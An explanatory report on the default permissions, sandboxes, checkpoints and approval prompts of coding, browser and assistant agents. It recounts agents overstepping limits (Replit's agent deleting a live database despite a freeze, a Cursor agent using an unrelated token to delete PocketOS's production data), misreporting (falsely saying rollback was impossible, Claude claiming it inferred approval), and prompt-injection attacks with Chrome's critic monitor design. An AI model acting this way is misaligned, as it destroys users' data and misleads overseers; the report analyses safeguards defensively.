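**Cursor** has looser network defaults in the cloud than on the developer's machine, where its sandbox allows only listed sites. Cursor's *Secrets & Network* acknowledges that an agent that runs every command automatically could be tricked into uploading code to a malicious site. Users can restrict the network to an allowlist, but this is off by default. Cursor removes runtime secrets from tool results, chat transcripts and commits, which prevents accidental leaks. But the secrets are still environment variables, so a program the agent starts could read them and send them out. Build secrets are safer because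 the running agent never has them.

Cognition's documentation for **Devin** is less clear about merging. *SDLC integration* describes human engineers reviewing Devin's pull requests before deciding whether to merge them. But Cognition's GitHub setup instructions recommend branch protection so that the required checks pass "before Devin can merge changes". This suggests that Devin may be able to merge its own work if the repository allows it. Administrators can restrict Devin's network and Git access through security profiles, but Cognition says every restriction is optional.

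### One library update in Copilot and Codex

Suppose a developer asks the agent to update a public software library because the installed version has a known flaw. The agent has to download the new version, record it in the project's files and test that everything still works.

Copilot can normally do all of this in one session. The package library is on the recommended allowlist, so the download succeeds, and any installation code runs behind the firewall. If the installer also tries to fetch a file from the library maker's own website, the firewall blocks it and GitHub adds a warning to the pull request. The developer then has to decide whether to allow that address.

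Copilot can run the tests on its own machine, but someone with write access has to look at the changes before starting the project's automated workflows. If the repository requires approval before merging, a colleague has to approve the changes, because the developer who asked for them can't. A person then merges them.

Codex fails at an earlier step, when it tries to install the new release. Setup installs the versions that the project already lists, and the agent has no network connection to download another after it changes the version number. It can still edit the file and run the tests, but they would run against the old version, so a pass would be little evidence that the update works.

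The developer can add the new version to the setup script and start again. This keeps the agent offline, but the developer has to do part of the work by hand. Turning on the "Common dependencies" list is easier, but the list will probably stay on for later tasks in that environment that don't need it. If the library comes from a private source that needs a secret, the download has to happen during setup even if the agent has internet access, because Codex removes the secret before the agent starts.

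When Codex finishes, the developer checks the changes and opens a pull request, which is then subject to the repository's own rules. GitHub's documentation describes its hold on workflows as a restriction on Copilot, so tests or deployments may start immediately when a developer opens a pull request for Codex.

### Do people review what they merge?

Requiring a person to merge the agent's code doesn't ensure that the person has read it. Evidence from 2026 on related decisions gives some reason for concern. In a study by Salerno and colleagues, one developer skipped reading the code to meet a deadline, and Anthropic's paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the number of prompts grew. Cloud agents could tire reviewers in a similar way, since one developer can start many tasks at once and each may end in a pull request.

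Neither finding measures how carefully people review agents' pull requests, and there are reasons to expect them to review these more carefully than approval prompts. A pull request shows the whole change after the work has stopped, while an approval prompt interrupts a task to show one command. A colleague can also read the pull request. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, though often for reasons unrelated to safety.

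The library update is harder to review. The pull request may contain little more than a new version number and a long list of packages that changed with it, so a reviewer can read every line without seeing any of the code inside those packages. Copilot's check against the malware database helps with known threats, but the database may not yet list a release that an attacker tampered with that morning.

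Review also comes too late to prevent a leak. If a planted instruction makes the agent send the source code to a stranger, the upload happens before anyone reviews the pull request, which may look normal. Codex's closed network can stop the upload even if nobody reviews the result carefully, while with Cursor's default settings a reviewer could at best discover it afterwards.

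## Can the user undo what an agent did?

Users can usually undo an agent's edits to files, because Git or the agent's own software keeps the earlier versions. Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot save these versions automatically. Users are less certain to be able to undo a shell command, and none of these products can reverse a change in an outside service. In July 2025 and April 2026, agents deleted two companies' live databases. Both companies recovered their data, but one didn't know for more than 30 hours whether it would.

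### What checkpoints restore

Git can restore any committed version of a file. It can't restore uncommitted changes, files that were never added, or files it is set to ignore, which often include passwords and local databases. An agent can change a lot between commits, so many products also copy files during a session and store these copies, called checkpoints, separately from the project's Git history.

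Claude Code creates a checkpoint for each prompt. Before its editing tools change a file, it saves the old contents, and the `/rewind` command restores them. According to Anthropic, as of September 2026 it kept copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and deleted them about 30 days after the session last saved one.

Claude Code can't rewind changes made by shell commands because it doesn't track them. Suppose the agent moves a feature by changing three files with its editing tools and then deleting the old folder with `rm -r`. Rewinding restores the three files but not the folder, so the restored code refers to files that no longer exist. Git can bring the folder back only if someone committed it. In accept-edits mode, Claude Code can run `rm` in the working folder without asking, so the user may not know that anything is missing.

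| Product and date | On by default | What a restore brings back | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, September 2026 | Yes | Files changed with its editing tools | Shell commands, most edits by helper agents, linked files |
| Cursor, July 2025 | Yes | The agent's changes to code | The user's own edits |
| Gemini CLI, after version 0.11.0 | No | The whole project | Anything outside the project |
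| Copilot in VS Code, November 2026 | Yes | Affected files in the workspace | Terminal commands, deployments, outside services |
| Copilot CLI, September 2026 | Yes | Files Copilot changed | Files over 10 MB, turns that change more than 500 files |

Gemini CLI saves the most, but only if the user turns the feature on, according to Google's *Checkpointing*. When the user approves a file edit, Gemini CLI copies the whole project into a separate Git repository in the home folder. Restoring that copy should therefore also undo any changes that shell commands have since made to project files. But Google describes these snapshots as coming before file edits, so an agent that used only shell commands might leave no snapshot. Consumers lost access to Gemini CLI in June, but Google (2026) kept it available to people with paid API keys.

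Copilot gained checkpoints in VS Code 1.103, which GitHub (2025) announced that August. Users can also keep or undo individual edits without rewinding the conversation. Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* notes that these edits are saved to disk before review, so a test or a running application uses them before anyone has accepted them.

GitHub describes Copilot CLI's restore feature in two incompatible ways on the same page. According to the main text, a restore affects only files that Copilot changed and leaves the user's later edits alone. According to a warning further down, it reverts the entire workspace, including manual edits and the results of shell commands, and deletes new files. In May 2026, GitHub described an earlier design that took a snapshot of the whole workspace, so the warning is probably left over from that design. Under either description, users can protect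 their own work by copying or committing it before rewinding.

Cursor's restore button is also sometimes missing. In the forum thread *"Restore checkpoint" missing*, Cursor acknowledged that in version 3.15.6 the button often didn't appear in long or reopened chats, even when the checkpoint existed. In another thread, *Restore Checkpoint not an option*, it explained that cloud sessions have no restore button by design, because the changes happen on a remote machine.

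The open-source agent Hermes covers some of what the others miss. Its developer, Nous Research, lists terminal commands that trigger a checkpoint, including `rm`, `mv` and `git reset`. With a checkpoint, the user could recover the deleted folder in the example above. Checkpoints would probably not help with Wu and colleagues' hidden-tool tasks, where a harmless-looking command starts a program that does the damage.

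### A deletion that took Git's history with it

Git normally stores a project's history in the project's own folder, so an agent that can delete the project can delete the history too. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a 2026 case in which Claude Code deleted both. The story comes from a since-deleted Reddit post, so the details are hard to check.

A developer asked the agent to repair software for analysing stock-options data, and told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The test copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to another location, in this case the live files. When the agent cleaned up the test copy, it followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. It also destroyed the file contents stored in the Git repository, so Git could still list thousands of file names but could no longer recover what was in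 them.

Claude Code's checkpoints would probably not have helped, because they don't cover deletions by a command or script. With a copy on a remote server, the user could have recovered everything up to the last upload. Preventing the deletion would have required the operating system to confine the agent to the test folder and check each file's actual location. Claude Code's sandbox can set such limits, but not on native Windows.

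Codex's rule that commands can't write to `.git` would have protected less. Codex would still have let a command delete the live files if they were inside the workspace, but the history needed to restore the committed ones should have survived.

### Replit, July 2025

Replit is a service on which people build and host applications by describing them to an agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was using it to build an application for that community. Nine days and more than 100 hours into the project, the agent deleted the live database. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

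Lemkin had repeatedly declared a freeze on changes, eleven times in capital letters. The agent also had instructions not to proceed without human approval, according to Fortune (2025). But the freeze and the instructions were only messages in the conversation, and SaaStr says Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze. The agent ran some database queries that came back empty, then ran destructive commands. It later wrote that it had panicked. A model will produce an explanation like this whenever asked, so it is weak evidence of what went wrong.

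The deletion was possible because Replit, by default, used one database for both development and live data. An agent may reasonably empty a table and start again during development, but here the same command deleted real records. SaaStr's team hadn't realised that development and live data shared a database.

The agent then falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin wrote in an 18 July post, which LatestLY reproduces, that the rollback had worked. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he would have given up on data that Replit still held.

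Two days later, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company had started to separate development and production databases automatically. Replit also promised to improve its restore system, add a planning mode in which the agent can't change anything, and give the agent access to Replit's documentation. By late July, Replit was applying the separation to all new apps, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*.

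As of December 2026, Replit doesn't let its agent modify the production database. The agent can view production data only through a read-only copy. It can change the structure of the development database, for example by adding or deleting columns, and Replit applies those changes to the production database when the user publishes a new version. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. If someone deletes a whole production database, Replit can recover it for seven days afterward.

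Separate test and live databases would have prevented the loss, because the agent would have deleted only test data. Planning mode would also have prevented it, but only while Lemkin had it on, and SaaStr notes that it isn't a true freeze. The rollback could only repair the damage afterwards, and restoring an older copy of a live database can erase whatever customers have entered since the copy was made.

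The separation still has weak points. A user who renames a column and doesn't confirm the rename when publishing loses the column's data. Replit also acknowledges that an app may use an outside database whose connection the user has stored in the project, and the agent might be able to change live data there. Some users want the old arrangement back. In the Replit forum thread *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one user calls the separation "a little annoying", and another suggests connecting the live app to the development database, which would recreate the conditions of July 2025.

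### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database, which was hosted on Railway. The founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where a team tests changes before release, when it ran into a login problem. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and deleted the volume with a single request to Railway, which took nine seconds.

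Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete data. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource. Railway's Abdelwahab contradicts this in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writing that customers could limit a token to one project or environment. But Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest route gave this token more access than the work required.

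Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its programming interface, which scripts and agents use, deleted them immediately. The delay therefore protected people using the dashboard, who were more likely to notice a mistake, but not agents. The volume's backups also appeared to be gone, and PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. Railway later recovered the data. It keeps separate offsite backups for disasters, whether or not a customer has set up backups.

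In response, Railway announced on 1 May that it had applied the 48-hour delay to its programming interface and was delaying the deletion of backups as well (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). The delay doesn't prevent such a deletion, but the customer can undo it if someone notices within 48 hours. PocketOS lost its database on a Friday afternoon, so it would have had until Sunday afternoon. A company that doesn't work at weekends could miss that deadline.

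Several other defaults could have prevented the deletion. A token limited to managing domains couldn't have deleted a volume, and a network limit that excluded Railway would have blocked the request. Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a message to the owner's phone. Crane's account doesn't include Cursor's approval mode, so it isn't clear whether Cursor should have asked first. PocketOS (in its project rules) and Cursor had both instructed the agent to avoid destructive actions, but as at Replit, no software enforced those instructions. Cursor's checkpoints couldn't restore the lost data because it wasn't in the project's files.

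Getting the data back also didn't undo the consequences. On the Saturday, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping them piece reservations together from payment records, calendars and emails.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases like these, in which agents caused harm with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data security, so it has an interest in reporting such harm. The count also doesn't show how often agents cause harm, because it covers only known cases.

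### Why a sent email is harder to take back

A file is only data, so a user can restore it exactly from a saved copy without anyone else's help. Other people also usually don't rely on a coding agent's work until someone merges or deploys it, which leaves time to find mistakes.

Once an agent has sent an email, the recipient has a copy and may already have acted on it, so the user can send a correction but can't undo the email's effects. An "undo send" button only delays the message for a few seconds, much as Railway now delays deletions. A purchase may be refundable, but on the seller's terms, and the buyer may have to pay a fee or pay more to buy a cancelled ticket again. Personal assistant agents also routinely handle information such as home addresses, and once one has disclosed an address, nobody can make the recipient forget it.

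Coding agents can also take actions that can't be undone, such as sending private code to a stranger or deploying faulty code to live customers. For changes to deployments, issues and databases, Microsoft advises Copilot users to use the outside service's own recovery tools. The user then depends on defaults chosen by another company, as PocketOS did.

Abdelwahab wants services to make destructive actions slow and recovery fast. Unlike an approval prompt, this doesn't depend on the user paying attention when the agent acts. A delay works well for a deleted volume, which can sit unused for two days at little cost, but an email held that long would often be useless. For messages, purchases and personal information, a safe default therefore has to prevent the mistake, for example by having the agent write a draft that the user sends.

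## What may browser and desktop agents do by default?

A browser agent reads, clicks and types on websites, and a desktop agent does the same in a computer's programs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict payments by default, but their products differ in whose logins the agent uses and whether it needs permission for each site. ChatGPT's cloud browser starts signed out and asks before it opens a new site. Claude in Chrome and Gemini in Chrome work inside the user's own browser, where the user may already be signed in to many accounts. The agent in Perplexity's Comet browser does too, but its defaults for individual users are unclear.

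### Logins, strangers' text and no project folder

When someone signs in to a website, the site stores a small piece of data, called a cookie, in the browser to identify them on later visits. An agent working in that browser sends the same cookie, so the site treats the agent's clicks as the user's. A browser may be signed in to an email account, a bank and an employer's systems at once, although most tasks need only one or two of them.

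Browsers normally keep sites apart, so code on a shopping page can't read the messages open in another tab. An agent can cross that barrier because its tasks often involve moving information between sites. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, warns that an attacker who took over an unrestricted agent could use it to steal data from other sites where the user is signed in.

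An attacker may only need to post text online to target a browser agent, because the agent reads product reviews, adverts and social media posts while deciding what to do next. A coding agent also reads text from strangers, in packages and bug reports, but much of what it reads comes from the developer's own team. It also works in a project folder, which gives a sandbox an obvious boundary. A browser agent planning a trip, by contrast, may need an airline, several hotels, a calendar and an email account, and the user can rarely list all the sites in advance.

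### Starting signed in or signed out

The table gives the defaults for individual users, except where an employer has changed them.

| Product and date | Logins | Access to sites | Payments and messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT cloud browser, November 2026 | Separate browser; later tasks reuse its logins | Asks before each new site | Asks before payments and other commitments |
| Codex Chrome extension, June 2026 | User's Chrome profile | Asks before each new site | Has confirmations, but OpenAI doesn't list them |
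| Claude in Chrome, newer side panel, August to November 2026 | User's Chrome profile | Automatic check; asks before financial sites | Can't make purchases; automatic check on messages |
| Gemini in Chrome, July 2026 | User's Chrome profile | User approves a plan; asks before sensitive financial and health sites | User completes payments; aims to ask before sending messages |
| Comet, November 2025 | User's Comet browser | User chooses whether to allow browsing once or automatically | Asks before logins and purchases |

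OpenAI replaced most of its browser products during 2026. It scheduled its Atlas browser to stop working on 9 August, according to its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. By September, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* said agent mode was no longer available and directed users to ChatGPT Work, a mode for longer tasks.

ChatGPT Work can use a cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer and keeps its own cookies. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the cloud browser doesn't use the tabs, saved passwords or logins in the user's browser. In July, OpenAI limited it to public pages, and a task stopped if a site required a login or payment. In late August, the technology site Notebookcheck reported that it could now sign in to sites.

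When a task requires signing in, a review model checks the request for signs of phishing, and then the user types the password into a secure form that hides it from the agent. The agent stays signed in for later tasks until the login expires or the user clears that site's data, so a regular user's cloud browser may eventually be signed in to many of the same accounts as their own browser. Hiding the password stops an attacker from stealing it through the agent, but doesn't limit what a misled agent can do in the account.

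Google and Anthropic also keep passwords from the model. Gemini can sign in through Google Password Manager if the user permits it for that site, and Claude can use the password manager 1Password in a similar way. If an account is already open, the agent can use it without signing in, so neither arrangement applies. Anthropic therefore recommends a separate browser profile with no access to banking, healthcare or government accounts, but users have to set it up themselves.

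On the desktop, OpenAI offers both a built-in browser with its own cookies and logins (*Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*) and an extension that works in the user's existing Chrome profile (*Codex Chrome extension*). It advises people to use the built-in browser for public pages and the extension only when a task needs accounts they are already signed in to. Atlas also offered a logged-out mode, but it was optional.

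### Permission for each site

By default, ChatGPT's cloud browser asks the user about each new site. The user can instead let ChatGPT review the address and ask only if it seems unsafe, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. All three options are new, since University of Washington researchers found no such settings for the remote browser in agent mode in late May and early June.

When an agent requests permission to use a site, the user has to judge whether the site is trustworthy, but even a trustworthy site can contain a prompt injection. Allowing a large shopping site, for example, exposes the agent to every review its customers have posted. Permission prompts are more useful for keeping the agent away from sites it has no reason to visit. If someone asks the agent to find a restaurant and it requests access to their email, they may notice that something is wrong.

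Claude in Chrome now asks for approval less often. In the older side panel, Claude's manual mode shows the user a plan listing the sites it will use, and it needs permission to go beyond them. The newer panel runs as a session of Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, and defaults to "Automatically approve", according to the company's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. As in Claude Code's auto mode, an automatic check blocks risky actions or refers them to the user, and approval prompts return after repeated blocks. By November, the newer panel had replaced the older one on the Max, Ultra and Team plans, and Anthropic was extending it to Pro.

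Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* lists adult sites and known piracy sites as blocked, though Anthropic expects its lists to be incomplete. In August 2025, Anthropic also blocked financial sites, but by November 2026 Claude could open them with the user's permission. For organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, the Claude in Chrome extension is off by default. After an administrator turns it on, it can't open any site until the administrator allows some.

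Gemini's auto browse feature shows the user a plan before it starts. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* explains that Gemini then chooses which sites to use and may share the user's personal information with them, so users can approve the plan without knowing every site that will receive their details. Gemini asks before opening sites with highly sensitive financial or health data, and Chrome recognises some of these from a fixed list.

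Sources conflict on whether Comet asks for approval. ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant* describes a November 2025 update that lets users browse for themselves, allow the agent to browse once, or let it act automatically. Reviewers for MIT's AI Agent Index never saw Comet ask for approval, but they may have tested an earlier version or never reached an action that triggers a prompt.

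Perplexity's controls for companies are clearer. Morales, in *Managing Comet Assistant permissions*, explains that administrators can give the agent full control of a site, let it only read the site, or block it. These site settings override the general setting, so if an administrator turns the agent off for the whole company but leaves one site on full control, the agent can still act on that site.

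In late November 2026, two users sued Perplexity, alleging that its Comet browser kept recording the web addresses they visited after they switched off data collection. CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature* reports that Perplexity had not immediately responded. Neither a site permission nor an approval prompt would prevent this kind of data collection by the company.

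### Payments, messages and supervision

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic handle purchases differently. ChatGPT asks for confirmation in the chat before making a payment or confirming a booking. Gemini may do everything up to the final step and then ask the user to take over, and it does the same for accepting terms of service or creating an account. Anthropic's guide lists purchases among the actions Claude must not take even with permission, along with creating accounts and permanently deleting files or messages.

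Messages have weaker protection in Claude's default mode, where an automatic check can let an email through without asking the user. Anthropic advises people to watch closely or switch to manual approval when the agent sends messages in their name. Google aims to have Gemini ask before it sends a message, submits a form, changes the user's data or schedules an event. OpenAI's rule covers actions that are hard to reverse or create a commitment. That could include sending a message, but OpenAI's examples are bookings and payments.

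Some of these rules don't work as fixed limits. Anthropic's list of prohibited actions includes following instructions found in emails and web pages, which is what a model does when a prompt injection succeeds. Anthropic's permissions guide lets Claude enter sensitive data into a website with the user's explicit permission, but its safety page lists entering such data as prohibited. The permissions guide also requires permission for some actions in every mode, yet it describes "Skip all approvals" as a mode in which Claude never pauses to ask.

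OpenAI has moved away from requiring users to watch its agents. ChatGPT agent had a "watch mode" that required supervision on certain sites, and the agent in Atlas paused on financial sites to make sure the user was watching. The cloud browser can keep working after the user has closed the computer. OpenAI describes no similar requirement for it and relies instead on the agent to stop at the right moments.

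Google calls monitoring the most important protection against the risks of auto browse. But Gemini can work on several tasks at once, and subscribers to Google's most expensive plan can start up to 200 a day. Nobody could watch that many closely, so the prompts matter more for heavy users than the advice to monitor.

### Agents that control desktop programs

ChatGPT can't control desktop programs until the user installs its Computer Use plugin. On a Mac, the user then has to grant two system permissions, according to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*. Screen Recording lets ChatGPT see what other programs display, and Accessibility lets it operate their controls. Both permissions apply across the machine, so ChatGPT's own settings have to restrict the agent to particular programs.

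Permission for a program is even broader than permission for a website. An email program may contain several accounts and years of messages, and a file manager can reach most of the disk. OpenAI lets users review the programs they have chosen to always allow and remove any they no longer need. OpenAI's Computer History feature records activity so that ChatGPT can recall earlier work. It is off by default, and users choose which programs and sites it includes.

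ChatGPT's built-in browser supports downloading files and installing extensions, neither of which the agent in Atlas could do. OpenAI says ChatGPT "may ask" before it saves a file, so it's unclear whether it asks by default. That default is important because a hostile page could use a download to put something on the user's machine.

### How Chrome limits Gemini to relevant sites

Parker describes Google's design for Chrome, in which Gemini's main model, the planner, reads web pages and proposes each action, such as opening a site or clicking a button. Google trains the planner to resist known attacks and marks web content so that the model gives it less authority than the user's request. But the planner has to read the pages, so Google assumes that an attacker may still influence it.

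A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether every proposed action serves the user's goal before Chrome carries it out. The critic receives only a description of the action, not the unfiltered page, so hostile text can't reach it directly. If it rejects the action, the planner receives the reason and tries again. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

Chrome also uses two lists to limit which sites the agent can use for a task. The agent can only read sites on the first list, but it can also click and type on sites on the second. When the planner tries to add a site, a separate check determines whether the site is relevant to the task, again without reading any untrusted web content. Chrome can withhold content from all other sites from the model, including an advert embedded in a page that the agent is allowed to read.

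Suppose a user asks Gemini to find a soup recipe and order the ingredients. The recipe site belongs on the read-only list, and the grocery shop belongs on the list of sites where the agent can also type. Someone has posted a comment under the recipe instructing the agent to copy the user's latest email into a reply. To do this, the planner first has to open the email site, which the relevance check should reject because the task doesn't involve email. Even if the model already had the email, the agent couldn't post it under the recipe, because it can't type on a read-only site.

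An agent could also leak the email just by opening an attacker's web address with the message's text added to the end. Chrome therefore allows model-written addresses only if they are known and public. This check follows a fixed rule, so manipulating the model doesn't bypass it.

Google first shipped the design without the read-only list. In December 2025, Parker wrote that Chrome tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act, so in the soup example, the agent could have typed on the recipe site as well as read it. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, says that Chrome limits the agent to relevant sites but doesn't mention the read-only list, so it is unclear whether Google has added it.

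Even the full design offers less protection when the hostile text and the private data are on the same site. If the user asks Gemini to answer their email, the email site is relevant and the agent needs to type there. An attacker could plant a message telling the agent to forward a contract to someone, and the critic would have to determine from a short description whether doing so counts as answering email. The main safeguard is then Google's confirmation before sending, which works only if the user checks the recipient.

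Unlike Google's critic, the automatic check in Anthropic's Claude in Chrome has access to the latest screenshot, which may contain the attacker's text. The screenshot probably also makes the action easier to assess, since the effect of a click depends on what is on the page at that point. Google's critic is harder to mislead but has less information for judging an action. Neither company has published a test that compares the two approaches.

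### How often prompt injections succeed

Anthropic reports that, with its current safeguards and Claude Opus 4.8, fewer than 0.08% of attacks (one in 1,250) succeeded in an internal test that combined techniques known to work. Anthropic doesn't give the number of attempts, but there must have been more than 1,250 unless every attack failed.

There is also no matching figure with the safeguards off, so readers can't tell how much they contributed. In August 2025, Anthropic tested an early version of the extension working without approvals, and attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. Willison reports that the test had 123 cases. When Anthropic later released an improved version of the extension, it compared four models with no safeguards, the original safeguards and the improved ones. The fall from 11.2% to under 0.08% probably reflects real progress,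 but Anthropic has changed both the model and the safeguards since then, and the two tests may not be equally hard.

A low attack success rate can still matter on the web because many agents can read the same planted text. If 100,000 agents read a hostile page and 0.08% followed its instructions, the attacker would succeed 80 times. The number would probably be lower for most attackers, who are likely less skilled than Anthropic's testers. But an attacker who found a technique the test didn't cover could succeed much more often.

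OpenAI and Google warn in their help pages that their safeguards don't remove the risk, but they don't state there how often attacks succeed. Parker writes that Google measures how often automatically generated hostile sites mislead its agent, without publishing the results. Google pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for showing that they can break through the agent's security limits. The Trajectory Labs comparison from July doesn't show how often attacks succeed with all safeguards in place, because it left out the protections in each company's browser extension.

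Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* (2026) reports that the security company Zenity found flaws in Comet, Perplexity's commercial AI browser, that let an attacker steal local files and passwords while the user received the expected answer. Perplexity fixed the underlying problem before Zenity disclosed it. According to TechRadar's *Experts say Perplexity's AI Comet browser can be hijacked*, the fix stops the agent from opening local files even when instructed to, but the user can still open them.

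### Zhang and Wang's study of 18 web agents

Yi Evie Zhang and Ge Wang analysed how 18 commercial web agents obtain permission from users, and presented the work in April 2026 at CHI, a human-computer interaction conference. According to Michael and Roesner's summary, three problems were widespread: permissions were too coarse, options for withdrawing them were missing or deceptive, and the permission that took effect was broader than the one the user appeared to give. The study predates OpenAI's current browser products, but their documentation shows why these problems are hard to avoid.

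Coarse permissions are still common. ChatGPT users can allow or block a site, but no documented setting lets the agent read email without being able to send it. Claude users also choose whether to allow actions on a site, with extra prompts for a few actions. Of the products compared here, only Comet has a documented read-only setting, and only company administrators can control it.

Users can withdraw permission more easily than the study's findings might suggest, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all document lists where users can remove earlier approvals. However, someone who removes a site from the allowed list in ChatGPT's cloud browser probably stays signed in there until they also clear the site's data, so approving the site later would give the agent access to the account again.

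Zhang and Wang call the third problem a gap between "interaction-level" and "system-level" authorisation. The Codex Chrome extension is an example. Codex requests permission for one website at a time, but Chrome may prompt the user at installation to let the extension read and change data on all websites and read the browsing history from all their signed-in devices. Codex's own software enforces the narrower limits. If that software has a flaw, the extension could reach whatever Chrome's broader permission allows.

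### What replaces the sandbox, the command prompt and version control

Browser and coding agents share the same basic controls, but these are harder to apply to websites. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 16 of 21 commercial agent systems let people configure what the agent can access, 15 ask for approval while it works, and 14 let people write rules.

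A separate browser is the closest substitute for a sandbox. ChatGPT's cloud browser can't read the user's disk or use accounts the user is signed in to elsewhere, much as a cloud coding agent can't reach the developer's laptop. Chrome limits its agent to relevant sites, which resembles a network allowlist except that a model chooses the entries for each task. Comet blocks access to local files, a fixed limit like those in coding sandboxes. But OpenAI can turn off Codex's network access by default because much programming works offline, whereas a browser agent needs a network connection to work at all.

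Approval prompts are also less dependable on the web. Codex can ask for approval when its sandbox blocks a command, but an operating system can't detect that a button labelled "Continue" places an order. The browser's software has to infer this from the page, using fixed rules where possible and a model otherwise. Parker writes only that Chrome's agent "will try to pause" before such actions, and Google lists buying something without permission among the mistakes Gemini might make.

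A user who can't judge a long shell command can usually judge a request to pay a named shop $40. Users may therefore make better decisions about web actions than developers make about coding agents' requests, if the prompts for web actions are rare and include the details that matter. None of the vendors has published approval rates that would test this.

Browser and desktop agents have no real equivalent of version control. Chrome marks the pages Gemini visited in the browsing history and logs its steps, which helps the user find a mistake but doesn't reverse it. Whether the user can cancel an order or recover a deleted message depends on the website. The closest equivalent of a pull request is a task that stops before the agent commits the user to anything. In one of OpenAI's examples, the user asks ChatGPT to find an appointment at a vehicle licensing office and prepare the booking for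 approval. The user can then decline the booking without having to undo anything.

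## What may assistants connected to email, files and accounts do by default?

Personal assistants can usually read a linked account without asking each time. OpenAI and Meta require the user's approval for every purchase their agents make, but their rules for sending messages are looser. In Meta's Muse, choosing "Always allow" once can approve every later action of the same kind. In September 2026, such a permission led Muse to give a man's home address to a stranger. Anthropic announced in October that an automatic check would replace approval prompts by default in most of its Claude apps.

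### Linking an account and approving an action

A connector gives an assistant access to an outside service such as Gmail, and the user grants that access in two stages. In the first, the user signs in to the service and agrees to a list of permissions, usually through OAuth, a standard that gives the assistant its own digital key instead of the user's password. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* lists Google Drive, Outlook and GitHub among the services that ChatGPT can connect to this way. The service enforces the permissions, so if the key only allows reading, Gmail will block any attempt by the assistant to send a message.

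The second stage comes when the assistant tries to use the account. The vendor's software checks whether that kind of action needs the user's approval and, if so, asks for it. This permission can be much narrower than the first, but it is also weaker, because the key still works if the vendor's check fails. Someone who links an email account to get one letter answered may hand over a key to ten years of mail, with only the vendor's settings limiting what the assistant reads.

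OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* warns that changing an app's permission setting in ChatGPT doesn't revoke access the user has already granted at the outside service. To end that access, the user has to disconnect the account.

A single connector can contain dozens of separate actions. *Safety and approvals*, from the French AI company Mistral, gives the example of Linear, a project-tracking service. Users of Mistral's assistant, Work, can decide whether each action needs approval. Few people will go through dozens of settings, and some advice encourages them to approve a whole connector at once. *I'm getting "permission denied" when using tools*, from the to-do list service Remember The Milk, suggests that Claude Code users write an allow rule ending in a wildcard. That rule covers every action in the connector, so someone who only wanted to stop approving requests to read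 the list has also approved every change to it in advance.

### Five agents tested by hand

In late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner tested how such settings work in the ChatGPT and Claude chatbots, ChatGPT's agent mode, Codex and Claude Cowork. They started each agent in a clean environment with a new account. They linked the chatbots to a Gmail account made for the experiment and gave the desktop agents access to a local folder. Then they asked for something the agent should have been able to do, such as drafting and sending an email, and repeated the request in a new session under each available setting. Finally, they withdrew the permission and tried again.

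ChatGPT's chat mode was the strictest. It asked for approval before every action that had a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to turn off the prompts or approve actions in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which worked in a remote browser, had no permission settings. It opened Gmail without approval, although ChatGPT needed approval for this outside that mode.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* had promised that ChatGPT would request permission "before taking actions of consequence". The test result is consistent with that promise if OpenAI didn't count reading someone's email as consequential. Even so, a user who had learned from chat mode that ChatGPT always asks would have wrongly expected the same of agent mode.

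The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each connector action: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". When researchers selected "Needs approval" and asked for an email draft, Claude created it without asking for approval. The browser's log showed that the software had marked the request as not needing approval, but when the researchers asked why, Claude claimed to have inferred permission from their prompt. They got the same result at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. The harm was slight, because they had asked for the draft and a draft isn't sent to anyone. But the only stricter setting was to block the action, so a user who wanted a prompt every time couldn't get one.

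Cowork asked for permission to read or delete files in a folder but gave users no way to revoke it. New sessions started without the permission, but old sessions stayed in the app's history and still had it when reopened. As far as Michael and Roesner could tell, users could remove the permission only through the operating system's own controls, where those existed, or by uninstalling the app.

The researchers conclude that commercial agents tend towards one of two extremes, either prompting the user constantly or leaving decisions to a model that the user can't see or adjust. All five products are closed source, so the researchers inferred from the log what happened inside Claude.

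### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed afterwards

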